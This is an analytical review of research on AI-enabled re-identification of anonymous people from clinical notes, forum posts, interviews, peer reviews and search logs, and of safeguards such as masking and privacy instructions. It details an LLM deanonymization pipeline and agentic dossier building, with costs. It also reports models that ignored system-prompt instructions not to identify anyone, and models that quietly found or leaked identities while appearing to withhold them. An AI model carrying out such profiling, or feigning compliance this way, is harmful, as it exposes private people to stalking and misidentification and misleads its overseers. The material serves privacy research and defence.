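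*Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether patients can be identified from the text left after listed identifiers are removed. The researchers used 222,949 notes from a New York hospital, with those identifiers removed by software. They trained a small 2018 language model to guess six facts from what was left: the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance and whether they lived in a richer or poorer area, and the year and month of the note. An attacker could then look up everyone in the hospital's database who fitted the guesses and pick one at random. At best, this found the right patient 0.34% of the time, about 37 times as often as when the attacker guessed the most common value for each fact.

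This attacker has a hospital's complete patient database, which few outsiders have, but uses only six facts to identify each patient. Those facts have 5,760 possible combinations, so in a database of 170,283 patients, the number in the study, even guessing all six correctly would identify the right person only about 3% of the time. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a note that mentions a pregnant patient who loves dressage. Their attacker would use the hobby only to infer the patient's neighbourhood and wealth, whereas a curious neighbour would think of the local riding club. Wen and Li's agents, which could search for such details, still named the right person in most of their masked interviews.

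*What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (Ford, Pillinger and colleagues, 2025) is more optimistic. It recognises that notes can contain one-off details, such as living on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift, but considers the risk very low if the text is de-identified and stays in a secure system open only to approved researchers. Much of that protection comes from controlling who reads the text.

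### From hospital files to conversation

The evidence suggests that a list works well when the data have a fixed format, so that the publisher can find every listed item; when few other columns remain; when the publisher knows roughly what outside sources exist; and when the recipient has signed a contract not to identify anyone. HIPAA does not require such a contract under either route, but El Emam and colleagues recommend one. Where all four conditions hold, a list can be useful without covering every identifying detail, as its defenders say. Open conversation with an AI model meets hardly any of these conditions.

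The lack of a fixed format is probably the easiest problem to solve, because good detectors can find listed items in ordinary sentences. Speed is still an obstacle, since few users would wait a minute for each answer. The most sensitive set of three detectors that Maier and colleagues tried took 58 seconds per German letter, while a fast set took 0.3 seconds but found only 89% of the identifying words.

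The number of columns is a much harder problem, because a conversation has no fixed set of them. A hospital table doesn't record which musical instruments a person plays, but a conversation can include that detail as soon as a user asks about hobbies. In the smallest area that Safe Harbor permits, about 111 people share a sex and year of birth. One further detail that fits 1 person in 100 narrows that group to about one person.

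A model's developer also cannot know which outside sources a user has, since these include the web and whatever the user has heard from neighbours. Usage policies like OpenAI's forbid some misuse, but a company with millions of users cannot vet them the way a hospital vets a research team.

The debt charity could do better, because it controls both its files and its volunteers. It could require volunteers to sign an agreement, and it could log their questions. It could also give the model a table of age bands, regions and amounts owed instead of the full case notes. The model could not mention the oboe, because the table would not include it. But the model also could not help volunteers with anything that depends on a client's circumstances, and that help may be why the charity wanted the model.

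## How AI systems re-identify people from ordinary text

Narayanan and Shmatikov needed a table with a column for every film to attack the Netflix release. Forum posts and interviews aren't organized that way, so until recently anyone who wanted to identify an anonymous writer had to read the text closely and search by hand. Language models can now do both. Between 2023 and December 2026, researchers used them first to guess the traits of anonymous writers and then to name some of those writers, mostly from details that don't appear on the usual lists of sensitive data types. The people they named had usually left a lot of information about themselves online, so someone as obscure as the debt charity's client is probably much harder to find.

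### Guessing traits from comments

The best-known early experiment is in *Beyond Memorization*, by Robin Staab and three colleagues at ETH Zurich. They gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight traits of each user, including age, location, occupation and income. The first guess of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was right about 85% of the time. In one example, a commenter complains about getting stuck waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. The comment names no place, but the model answers Melbourne, which is known for this way of turning at junctions.

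"Right" here means the model agreed with people who had read the comments and labelled the traits they could infer. The test therefore left out any trait that a careful reader couldn't infer, and nobody checked the labels with the commenters. The main advance was lower cost, since the model did this reading for roughly a hundredth of what a person would charge.

All of this was attribute inference. Staab and colleagues did not look for names, and "a teacher in Melbourne" fits thousands of people. A list of sensitive data types could stop a model from stating some of its conclusions, such as a person's income, but no ordinary filter would catch the words "hook turn".

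### A four-stage search

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, by Simon Lermen and colleagues (February 2026), moves from inferring people's traits to identifying them. Its method takes one person's writing and searches a large pool of candidate profiles for the one that belongs to the same person. It follows the same outline as the Netflix attack but works on ordinary prose.

1. **Extract.** A language model reads everything the person has posted and writes a short profile, which can include their work, interests, way of writing and things they mentioned in passing. It does the same for the candidates.
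2. **Search.** Software turns each profile into an embedding, a long list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then makes a shortlist of the candidates whose numbers are closest to the person's.
3. **Reason.** A language model compares the shortlisted profiles with the person's and picks the likeliest, or decides that none of them fits.
4. **Calibrate.** Each proposed match gets a confidence score, and the attacker drops those below a chosen threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer wrong matches but also fewer right ones.

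To measure success, the researchers needed people whose accounts they could already connect. They found 987 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had posted links there to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts and then tried to find each person's account among about 89,000.

The method found about 55% of the accounts when the threshold was set so that 90% of its proposed matches were correct. A version of the Netflix attack adapted to professional details, such as employers, schools and programming languages, found 0.1%. When the researchers required 99% of matches to be correct, the full method found 45% of the accounts, and a version that stopped after the search stage found 4.4%. Most of the improvement at that level therefore came from having a model evaluate the shortlist, which used to require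 a person's patient work.

The method found a larger share of the accounts when there were fewer candidates. Among 1,000 candidates, it found 68% of the accounts at 90% precision. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate that it would find about 45% among a million.

In another test, an AI agent searched the open web, where there is no fixed pool of candidates, for the real identities of 338 Hacker News users. It worked from descriptions that left out their names, account names and personal web addresses. It named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

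These users were easier to find than most people. They had linked their forum accounts to LinkedIn pages, so they weren't trying to hide and may have written more openly. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures are probably too high for people who want to stay anonymous. They expect the rate of wrong guesses to apply better to this group, because a cautious attacker who finds little evidence can decline to answer. The models may also have seen the forum posts in training, but longer reasoning improved the results, so memorization is unlikely to fully explain them.

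A second experiment tests the argument against lists more cleanly, because the extracted profiles contained only opinions about films. The researchers took 9,781 Reddit users who had posted both in the site's largest film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones. They treated each user's posts in the large forum as one person's and their posts in the smaller forums as another's, then tried to match the two. In one invented example, two reviews of the same film praise the same actor, a rooftop fight and the neon lighting. A model might match the reviews on the grounds that three such specific remarks are unlikely to coincide by chance.

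The method matched only 8.5% of users at 90% precision, but the rate depended on how many films appeared in both sets of posts. It was 3.1% for users with one film in common and 48.1% for those with ten or more. Nearly half the users had only one, which explains the low average. People who mention ten films in both sets probably also write more about each one, so the number of films may not account for the whole rise. Still, card payments showed the same pattern. When the shops, dates and prices were given only roughly, four purchases singled out few customers, but ten singled out most.

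### When most targets have no match

In the experiments with fixed pools, every person sought was in the pool. A real attacker can't assume this, because many forum users have no LinkedIn page, and any profile the method proposes for one of them is wrong. If these people make up most of the targets, even a small rate of false matches can produce enough of them to outnumber the correct ones.

Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect. Let π be the share of targets who have a match in the pool. At a given threshold, the attack has three rates:

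- TPR, the share of targets with a match whom it matches correctly, which is the same as recall;
- FMR, the share of targets with a match whom it matches to the wrong person;
- FPIR, the share of targets without a match for whom it proposes someone anyway.

Precision is then

π × TPR ÷ (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

Suppose the three rates are 50%, 2% and 1%. If every target has a match, precision is 50 ÷ 52, or 96%. Now suppose the attacker has 10,000 targets and only 100 of them have a match. The attack finds 50 of those correctly and gets two wrong. It also proposes a match for 1% of the other 9,900, which adds 99 false matches, so precision is

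50 ÷ (50 + 2 + 99) ≈ 33%

Two out of three proposed names now belong to the wrong person, although the method works exactly as well as before.

An attacker can respond by raising the threshold. Lermen and colleagues split the posts of other Reddit users by date, with a one-year gap. From these data, they estimate that a strict threshold would still find about 9% of the people who have a match, at 90% precision, even if only one target in 10,000 had a match.

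That estimate is less reliable than it sounds. To reach 90% precision under those conditions, the attack could propose a false match for only about one in a million of the people who had no true match. The experiment included 5,000 such people, so a single false match would have meant a rate of 1 in 5,000. The estimate therefore seems to depend on the experiment having produced no false matches at the strictest threshold. If the true rate were 1 in 5,000, a test of this size would still have a 37% chance of producing none, and the real precision would be about 4%.

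So these results do not establish that someone could reliably identify a few people among a very large number of strangers. The task is much easier for an attacker who already knows that the target is in the pool, because π is then 1. The neighbour who knows that someone is a client of the debt charity is an example.

### Interviews with the names removed

Li used interviews from a set of 1,250 that Anthropic published in December 2025, including 125 with scientists. An AI interviewer asked each scientist to describe a recent research project from the first idea to the final result. Research projects are unusually good quasi-identifiers because few people work on the same narrow problem with the same methods, and scientists publish their results under their own names.

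Li first had a model pick out the interviews that mentioned published work, which left 24. A second model, with web search, looked for publications that matched each description and rated its confidence in each match. It gave its highest rating to matches for seven interviews. Li read those interviews and the proposed publications and accepted six of the matches. The seventh project was apparently still under review, although the model had found earlier papers by much the same group. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

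Finding the publication does not always identify the person. In some cases the match gave a name because the publication was a thesis, which has one author, but a paper with five authors leaves five candidates. The six matched interviews are 25% of those with a publication to find, but only about 5% of all the scientists. The 5% figure may rise even if AI does not improve, because some of the projects had not yet been published.

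Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 of the same interviews, and it proposed 11 names. The researchers rejected two because the interview contradicted the scientist's public record, and judged the other nine correct. In an illustration from their paper, with details changed to protect the scientist, the clues included references to biology and physical science and the use of British English, according to the technology site The Decoder. The agent then checked its candidate against preprints, a university profile and a page of published code. No list of sensitive data types includes British spelling, which tens of millions of people use, but it can still rule out most of a shortlist of American scientists.

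Being identified could harm these scientists. Some had criticised colleagues or admitted doubting their own technical skills. Others described uses of AI that might break their employer's rules.

Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the interviews appeared and suggested taking them down and asking the participants for consent again. Anthropic answered that the participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published and had been advised not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the removal of details "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified this in the dataset's description but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

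If the participants understood what they were agreeing to, this is a reasonable answer about consent. Li doubts that they all did, since the script for the general workforce, another group in the same dataset, promised that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". The advice would also have been hard to follow. The interviewer asked scientists to describe a research project and then asked follow-up questions about it. In several of Li's matches, the answers to those questions supplied the last details needed to make the match. A scientist could hardly have answered without giving details that identify the project.

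Anthropic's reply limits what we can conclude about safeguards from the experiment. If the company never meant the redaction to protect anyone, the result is better evidence of how much an ordinary conversation about work reveals than of how well careful redaction works. The experiment's other weakness is that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the matches.

### Recognising the writer

Lermen and colleagues identified people mainly by what they said, but writing style can also identify people. Scholars have long used sentence structure and the frequency of common words to determine who wrote a disputed text, usually by comparing it with samples from a short list of candidates. In November 2026, researchers reported that a model could often name the writer of a single text without samples or a list of candidates.

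*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) used peer reviews, the reports in which scientists assess each other's papers, normally without revealing their names to the papers' authors. One of the researchers, Hal Daumé III, had helped to run the programme of the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning, so the team had access to 15,136 reviews by 3,342 people that had never been public. As 一水 (2026), in *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁*, reports, they gave the reviews one by one to five models without web access and asked who had written each one. These are the shares the models got right:

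| Developer | Model | Correct names (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 55.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.8 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 37.7 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.3 |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | 5.4 |

The average reviewer wrote between four and five of the reviews, so always guessing the same typical name would be right about 0.03% of the time. Fable 5.2 did equally well on 398 private reviews from other conferences, getting 56% right overall and 68% of the longer ones.

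This is the strongest evidence so far that a model can identify the writer of an anonymous text. The conference's records show who wrote each review, and a model is unlikely to have memorised unpublished reviews.

Writing style may not be the only clue that identified the reviewers. Conferences choose reviewers for their expertise, so a review reveals its writer's field and often which methods they distrust. Reviewers also like to recommend citations, including some to their own papers. The overall identification scores don't separate the effect of these clues from that of sentence rhythm and word choice.

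A list of sensitive data types would be little help against identification by writing style. A typical review contains no name, address or illness for a filter to find. A lawyer could argue that style is a "behavioural characteristic", which would make an analysis of it biometric data under the GDPR when used to identify someone. But ordinary filters remove particular words, and a person's style is spread over the whole text, so a model could hide it only by rewriting everything.

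The targets were again people with a lot of published writing. Reviewers for a leading conference have usually published many papers, and the researchers found that models did better with familiar writers. The study also reports a 69% success rate on comments by very active Reddit users. According to 一水, the researchers warn that people who have published enough online can no longer assume that leaving their name off a text keeps them anonymous. A nurse who has published almost nothing leaves the model little writing to compare a text with, so if the debt charity's model quoted a letter from its client, a stranger probably could not use this method to identify her. A colleague who had kept the client's emails might do better by giving them to a model to compare with the letter.

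### From a name to a dossier

The most recent study, *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, starts from a known person instead. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes a dossier on someone using only sources that anyone can query online. Antipov (2026) explains in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* that the agent needs a name and enough information to tell the person apart from others with the same name. It can use social media, public registers, photographs and commercial databases, including services that search old data leaks.

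The agent starts with a person's name, which is a direct identifier, so it mostly does attribute inference. It also linked some volunteers to their anonymous accounts, which is re-identification because readers of those accounts did not know who wrote them.

The researchers produced dossiers on about 140 volunteers. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost around $100. Eighty-nine volunteers read their dossiers in full and completed a questionnaire. They rated the accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average, and the median reader found 11 items surprising. Their median estimate of the time a person would need to produce something similar was 30 hours. For a separate test, the researchers hired professional investigators who charged $72 an hour on average. At that rate, 30 hours of work would cost about $2,160.

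That separate test compared the agent with three investigators on 88 questions about seven of the volunteers, on topics such as family, relationships and where they lived. The investigators could use their usual paid databases and AI tools. They spent about four hours per case and answered 55% of the questions correctly, at an average cost of $284. The agent matched that accuracy for $16 and reached 78% for $70. It also correctly answered 15 questions that none of the investigators got right.

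The comparison is somewhat unfair to the investigators, who could not interview witnesses or visit places as they normally would. The sample was also small, at seven people, all of them volunteers. But for a privacy rule, the price matters more than which side did better. Most people have never had a detective look into their lives because nobody would pay $284 to find out about them, and far more people might pay $16.

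Some of what the agent found was very private. It worked out the dates of two relationships one volunteer had been in and found that they overlapped, which exposed an affair. In another dossier, it reported that a relative was in a psychiatric institution. One volunteer, quoted in 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), was sure that their home address was nowhere online and concluded that the agent must have inferred it. The address might instead have been in a commercial or leaked database. But Paleka and colleagues report that the agent did infer facts from indirect traces, such as time zones from the timestamps on published code. Antipov writes that old posts and material put online by relatives also contributed.

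Almost every list of sensitive data types includes addresses and a relative's mental illness. The agent still put both in the dossiers, so any refusal rules its underlying models had did not reliably stop it. A rule could have worked only by blocking the finished conclusion, because a detail such as a timestamp or a cousin's holiday photograph gives a model no reason to refuse.

The dossiers also contained mistakes. Almost 97% of the volunteers found at least one. A closer check of 20 dossiers found that about 3% of the statements were false and another 2% could not be settled. These figures fit together, because a dossier makes so many statements. With 100 independent statements and a 3% error rate, the chance of at least one error is

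1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 95%

The agent mistook a family cat with a Facebook page for a volunteer's sister, and wrongly accused another volunteer of exaggerating their achievements. According to 爱范儿, 13% of the false statements the researchers assessed could have caused serious harm. A reader who has confirmed a dozen facts in a dossier will probably also believe a false statement in it.

One volunteer tried to mislead the agent by planting false information online, such as a wrong birth year, a wrong home town, and thanks to an invented girlfriend in a paper. The agent noted in its dossier that the person seemed to be deliberately covering their tracks. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, increasing the cost of the search by 5%. This is a single case, but it suggests that planting a few false details may offer little protection.

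In the questionnaire, 42% of the volunteers thought AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, while 14% thought they should usually help.

### Which details identified people

The clues in these experiments can be sorted by whether a list of direct identifiers or sensitive categories would have covered them:

| Experiment | Direct identifiers of the target | Listed sensitive categories | Neither |
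|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Memorization*, the hook-turn comment | None | None | A local driving term |
| Lermen and colleagues, forum users | Removed | Possibly some demographic details | Employers, universities, careers, interests, names of people they knew |
| Lermen and colleagues, film fans | None | None | Films, ratings, dates, remarks |
| Li, scientists | Redacted | None reported | Technical terms, methods, timelines, make-up of the team |
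| *Frontier models need only one text*, reviewers | None | None, unless style counts as biometric data | Style, expertise, opinions |
| Paleka and colleagues, volunteers | Name given at the start | Possibly some, in commercial and leaked records | Old posts, photographs, timestamps, relatives' posts |

The cases of the film fans and the reviewers most strongly support premise 3, that no workable list can cover every identifying detail. A model that refused to discuss anything in the last column of those two rows could not talk about films or comment on a scientific paper.

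The forum users are a less clear-cut case. The researchers left in the names of their employers, universities and acquaintances because they judged that none of these was enough to identify the user alone. A strict filter that removed all names of people, organisations and places would have deleted much of this evidence. The agent's 67% success rate therefore measures what is possible after removing only direct identifiers, and removing more names might well have lowered it.

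## Masking and refusal put to the test

Two studies from 2026 were designed to test safeguards, unlike the search for the forum users. Ko and colleagues gave models pairs of tables to analyse, with and without an instruction to protect privacy. Wen and Li asked models to identify people from interviews, and compared the same kind of instruction with several ways of editing the text. Masking words of listed types left most of the interviews identifiable. Telling the models not to identify anyone worked much better on average, though some models did not follow it. That instruction forbids an act and names no type of data, so its success does not support rules based on lists of sensitive data types.

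### Two tables with one person in common

Ko and colleagues' test, InferLink, has 60 pairs of tables. In each pair, one table lists ten named people, the other lists ten unnamed people, and one person appears in both. The two tables share five columns. Three of these are broad, such as the kinds of product a customer buys, and two are more distinctive, such as how often the customer asks for refunds. Each table also has four columns of its own, which the model needs for its task. The shared details are personal traits and habits in 20 of the pairs, places and times in another 20, and a mixture in the remaining 20.

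The researchers tested each pair with three requests, making 180 cases. In the first, the user asks an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write many reviews also spend more. In the second, the user asks whether any customer appears in both tables, perhaps to check that anonymous reviewers are real buyers. In the third, the user gives a customer's number and asks for that person's anonymous record.

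When asked the ordinary question, GPT-5 linked the shared person's records in zero to five of the 20 pairs, depending on the type of detail, while Claude 4.5 linked them in 14 to 16. A random guess at the matching pair of rows would be right 1% of the time. Comparing the rows was a natural step in answering the question, and Claude 4.5 may have had no reason to treat it as a privacy matter. But a user who wanted only a statistic could have learned who wrote an anonymous review.

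Ko and colleagues then repeated the test with a privacy instruction in the system prompt. These are the averages over all types of detail, as percentages:

| Request | Model | Linked, no instruction | Linked, with instruction | Task done, no instruction | Task done, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | GPT-5 | 13 | 0 | 87 | 77 |
| Ordinary question | Claude 4.5 | 77 | 7 | 97 | 92 |
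| Find anyone in both tables | GPT-5 | 85 | 0 | 85 | 79 |
| Find anyone in both tables | Claude 4.5 | 92 | 7 | 98 | 82 |
| Find a particular person | GPT-5 | 85 | 2 | 87 | 82 |
| Find a particular person | Claude 4.5 | 98 | 3 | 99 | 45 |

The instruction nearly eliminated linking in every row. The loss in task performance varied much more, and was largest when a user asked Claude 4.5 for a particular person. Some loss was to be expected, because the instruction told the models to refuse such requests and offer overall statistics instead. But GPT-5 lost little under the same instruction, so most of the task did not depend on making the link. On ordinary questions, where linking was a side effect, Claude 4.5 lost only five percentage points.

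This is good evidence that a model can follow a rule against linking records, but weaker evidence of how well such a rule would work in everyday use, because the instruction described the test almost exactly. The model was told to expect one file with identities and one without, and not to match people through details the files share. A business that connects a model to its files may not know in advance which of them overlap. The tables were also tiny, and no two people in them were nearly alike. In a table of thousands, several people might share the details that were distinctive in the test, which would make linking harder.

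Without the instruction, the two models seldom refused even when the user asked for an identity. Claude 4.5 refused at most 10% of each kind of identity request. So did GPT-5, except when the user named a customer and the shared details were places and times. It refused 25% of those requests and still found the person 65% of the time. Ko and colleagues suggest that such requests look like tracking someone, which developers train models to avoid. If so, the type of data made GPT-5 more cautious, but only when the user also named a target.

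### The Netflix and AOL attacks again

In the same study, agents repeated two of the best-known attacks from the 2000s. For Netflix, the researchers drew 1,000 subscribers from the original release. They gave an agent a few of one subscriber's ratings, with errors of up to a star and up to 21 days, and asked which record they came from. The instructions were in plain language and the agent had no web access. These are the percentages of subscribers it found, next to the results of the original method with its date tolerance set to 21 days:

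| Ratings known | Original method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.2 | 79.2 | 53.3 |
| 4 | 91.8 | 94.8 | 97.3 |
| 6 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 93.1 |
| 8 | 98.8 | 99.0 | 97.3 |

With four or more ratings, the agents did about as well as a method that two specialists had designed for the purpose. GPT-5 showed the clearest gain with two ratings, where Claude 4.5 often left several candidates unresolved and its results varied widely between samples. The problem was easier than the original one because the target was always in the pool and the pool was smaller. Picking one person out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, compared with about 19 for Netflix's 480,189.

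The AOL test had no pool of candidates to match against. Ko and colleagues first used a model to discard search histories that seemed to contain the searcher's own name. From the rest, they chose 40 with repeated searches about the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. An agent built on Google's Gemini, with web access, named ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Ten out of 40 is not a general success rate, because the researchers had picked promising histories.

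The clues in these ten cases were seemingly harmless details, like the oboe. Some people had searched for things related to a business whose licence or web domain was on a public register. Others had looked up an unusual project or competition that also appeared elsewhere online. In one case the agent combined a specialised profession, some local institutions and the venues the person liked, none of which would have identified them alone. Once a search history is linked to a name, so are its searches about illness, debt or a family crisis. Most lists of sensitive data types include those subjects, but none include the clues that exposed them here.

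Ko and colleagues also tested the agent on 30 ChatGPT conversations, after replacing names, email addresses and file paths with placeholders. The agent identified one person by combining an affiliation, a research topic and the timing of events. The logs came from the researchers' own group, so they could check that the name was right. The other conversations mostly narrowed the search to a broad group of people. One success is too few to estimate a rate, but it shows that ordinary chats can still identify someone after this kind of masking.

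### Interviews with known subjects

Measuring how much a safeguard helps requires knowing the right answers, which were missing in Li's experiment and for the interviews in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. Wen and Li solved this problem with AgentDoxx, their collection of 822 artificial interviews.

The researchers started with people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum where users invite questions about their lives and work. A model collected facts about each person from the web pages they had linked to. Another model then wrote an interview in which that person discusses using AI at work, with instructions to hint at identifying facts instead of stating them. Reviewers checked the interviews that software had flagged and removed identifiers such as the titles of a speaker's own works. They also removed the names of all people. About half of the collected facts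 were stated or implied in the interviews. When 30 people tried to tell these interviews from real ones, they were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing.

Wen and Li then asked models to name each interviewee, allowing up to ten web searches and hiding results from the original forum. The five best set-ups named the right person in 47 to 48% of the 822 interviews. Finding the right page was the difficult part, since the models identified the person correctly 91% of the time once the name appeared in a search result.

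Averaged over all the set-ups, the models confidently and correctly identified 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors. Premise 2 predicts this difference, because a professor's employer, subject and publications are all online and seldom fit anyone else, whereas an actor shares every film credit with the rest of the cast.

Most people are much harder to find than these interviewees. Wen and Li searched all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews and found matches that held up over repeated runs for 43, or 3.4%. The artificial interviews are therefore more useful for comparing safeguards than for estimating how often an ordinary person would be identified.

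### Six defences

To test defences, Wen and Li took 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved, choosing some that nearly every model could solve and some that only a few could. They ran 12 set-ups on each version of the text. A set-up is a model with a particular amount of reasoning, with or without web search. The table gives the percentage of interviewees named correctly, and adds a variant of one defence:

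| Defence | Share of text changed | Average of 12 set-ups | Best set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 75.1 | 97.2 |
| Entity masking | 0.42 | 62.0 | 85.3 |
| Rewording passages that attacks had relied on | 0.91 | 48.4 | 72.7 |
| Entity masking, then paraphrase | 1.50 | 45.9 | 65.7 |
| Removing passages that attacks had relied on | 2.64 | 35.1 | 55.9 |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 0.85 | 34.2 | 56.6 |
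| Privacy instruction | 0 | 21.6 | 58.0 |

The average includes some weak attackers, such as an older model with no web search that was right only 11% of the time even on unedited text. Someone determined to find a person would use a strong model, so the last column is probably the better measure of safety. The privacy instruction is no longer ahead by that measure, and no defence keeps the best attacker below 50%.

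The last column also shows that Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, reached the 85.3% figure for masking on its own, so the figure did not depend on pooling successes across models.

False details worked well for such a small change to the text, defeating every attacker on 44 of the 143 interviews. Where they failed, the editing had often missed another passage with the same fact. Some models treated a false detail that contradicted the rest of the interview as a transcription error and kept the right candidate. This defence also makes the text untrue, which would ruin an interview for most research.

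Wen and Li gave a model the records of earlier attacks, including each attacker's searches and, for some, its reasoning, and had it mark the words that had revealed who the person was. They then trained a much smaller model to mark such words in new interviews without seeing any attack. Training reduced the share of text it marked from 8.2% to 2.7%, and raised the share of its marked text that matched the larger model's choices from 20% to 77%. It still missed about half of the words the larger model had marked.

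Removing these passages cut the average success rate to 35.1%, compared with 62.0% for entity masking. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because it deleted about six times as much text as masking did. When Wen and Li reworded the passages instead of deleting them, the average was 48.4%, slightly worse than for masking followed by paraphrase, though rewording changed less of the text. The small model therefore seems to find words that matter, but a good part of its advantage probably comes from deleting them.

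### Why masking by category misses the signal

The test used Microsoft's Presidio to mask the text. The answers in a typical interview total about 800 words, so changing 0.42% of the text alters only a few words. Reviewers had already removed people's names, which left the software less to mask. The 13-point drop is the additional effect of masking after that removal, and masking would look more useful on raw text.

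Ordinary phrases remained. Wen and Li give the example of a role mentioned together with a project and a length of time. The debt charity's client might say, "I've played in the orchestra here for six years, mostly after night shifts on the ward." The software might remove "six years", but it would leave the orchestra and the ward, which together could identify the client.

Tests on real interviews gave a similar result. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) used 53 of Anthropic's interviews that an earlier attack had matched to a person or a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. After Presidio masked the interviews, three models still matched 26, 27 and 40 of them. No model refused the task. This evidence is only partly independent because it comes from the same laboratory as AgentDoxx, and the true identities are again unconfirmed.

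In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) drew profiles from US census data and had a model write medical consultations, meetings and chats about the people in them. An attacking model then read the masked texts and guessed facts such as age, state, occupation and marital status. The researchers counted a person as re-identified if the attacker recovered a direct identifier or if its correct guesses fit fewer than five people in the United States.

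The attacker's success depended heavily on how a text expressed the facts. After Presidio masked the texts, the attacker re-identified 41% of people when the facts were in a standard form and 77% when they were in slang or unusual formats. Most tools barely helped when a text only implied the facts and contained no direct identifiers. The attacker succeeded on these texts 32% of the time with no masking, 30% with Presidio, and 28% on average across all the tools.

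Chew, Yao and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with Malaysian data in *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* and got a very different result. On English texts with implied facts, Presidio cut re-identification from 35% to 2%. This is the best recent result for masking by category, and a reason to be cautious about claiming that masking never works on indirect clues.

How the texts were written may explain some of the difference. At first the attacker could identify only 5% of people from them, so Chew and colleagues rewrote 61 of the 100 by hand to strengthen the local clues. If many of the added clues were names of places and institutions, a tool that removes such names would do unusually well. The studies also used different attacking models. In both, the attacker guessed only from a fixed list of facts that did not include playing the oboe, so a text could keep that detail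 and still count as safe.

Masking can also badly damage a text and still leave many people identifiable. Chew and colleagues scored how closely each masked text matched the original, with 1 meaning identical. On Malay texts that stated their facts openly, Presidio scored 0.17, yet the attacker still re-identified 40% of the people. A model told to remove personal information could use the meaning of a sentence to decide what to remove. It scored 0.92 and left 29% identifiable.

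### Telling the model not to identify anyone

Wen and Li's privacy instruction is two sentences long. It tells the model not to "identify, infer, or reconstruct" anyone's real identity from the description, and to avoid any behaviour that could help someone else do so. The user's message still asked for the name, so the model had to choose which to obey. Some models nearly always obeyed the instruction, and others carried on as before:

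| Model | Correct, no instruction (%) | Correct, with instruction (%) | Found the name while searching, with instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, long reasoning | 95.1 | 0.0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 96.5 | 0.0 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.2 | 2.1 | 26 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.2 | 7.0 | 33 |
| GPT-5 Mini, long reasoning | 84.6 | 11.2 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.2 | 50.3 | 67 |
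| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 61.5 | 58.0 | 62 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.7 | 47.6 | 57 |

Reasoning seems to help a model follow the rule. GPT-5 Mini named the right person in 58% of cases with minimal reasoning and in 11% when it reasoned at length. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern with images: GPT-5 refused more joining tasks the longer it reasoned. But ability alone does not make a model follow the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the best attackers, still named half of the interviewees.

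Across all 12 set-ups, the models gave a name in 727 of 1,716 responses despite the instruction. The success rates imply that only about 370 of those responses named the right person, and that the rest named someone who had nothing to do with the interview.

These results support refusal as a safeguard, but not refusal based on lists of sensitive data types, because the instruction does not mention health, addresses or any other type of information. It would forbid a model to identify someone from their taste in films but allow it to discuss an unnamed patient's illness, whereas a typical list would do the reverse. Ko and colleagues' instruction was also about an act. Neither study tested an instruction that listed types of data, so there is no direct comparison between the two kinds of rule. The closest thing to a list in either study is entity masking, which was the least effective defence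 in AgentDoxx.

A rule against an act works only if the model recognises the act. In AgentDoxx the user said outright that the aim was to identify someone, but Wen and Li also found that requests split into ordinary-looking steps were often not refused. The instruction also protects people only where someone has an interest in adding it. A company can put it in the system prompt of its own product, but a stalker who downloads Kimi K3 can leave it out. Editing the text before publication protects to some degree against every model, including those that nobody supervises.

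### What a model says and what it gathers

A model that withholds a name may already have found it. In Wen and Li's test, this happened in 37% of the 989 responses that named nobody. In one case the model made eight searches, two of which included the person's real name, received eight pages about that person and then returned an empty answer. The instruction did reduce searching, and the right name appeared in the results in 44% of all cases, down from 77% without the instruction.

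The model's searches can expose a person's name even if the answer leaves it out, though this perhaps matters little with a curious user who reads only the answer. Many products show users the searches a model makes, and companies often keep logs of them. The queries also send a real person's name, together with details from a supposedly anonymous interview, to an outside search service. And the next message in the conversation might draw out what the model has already found.

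Of the answers that withheld the name, 58% still gave details such as the person's job, employer or field of research. Much of this may only have repeated the interview, which the user already had. But in one response, the model wrote that it was withholding the identity and then described a research fellow in biochemical engineering, naming two institutions and an unusual type of lectureship. The interviews were supposed to leave out the names of institutions, so the model had probably found these itself. A user could type that description into a search engine and get the person's name.

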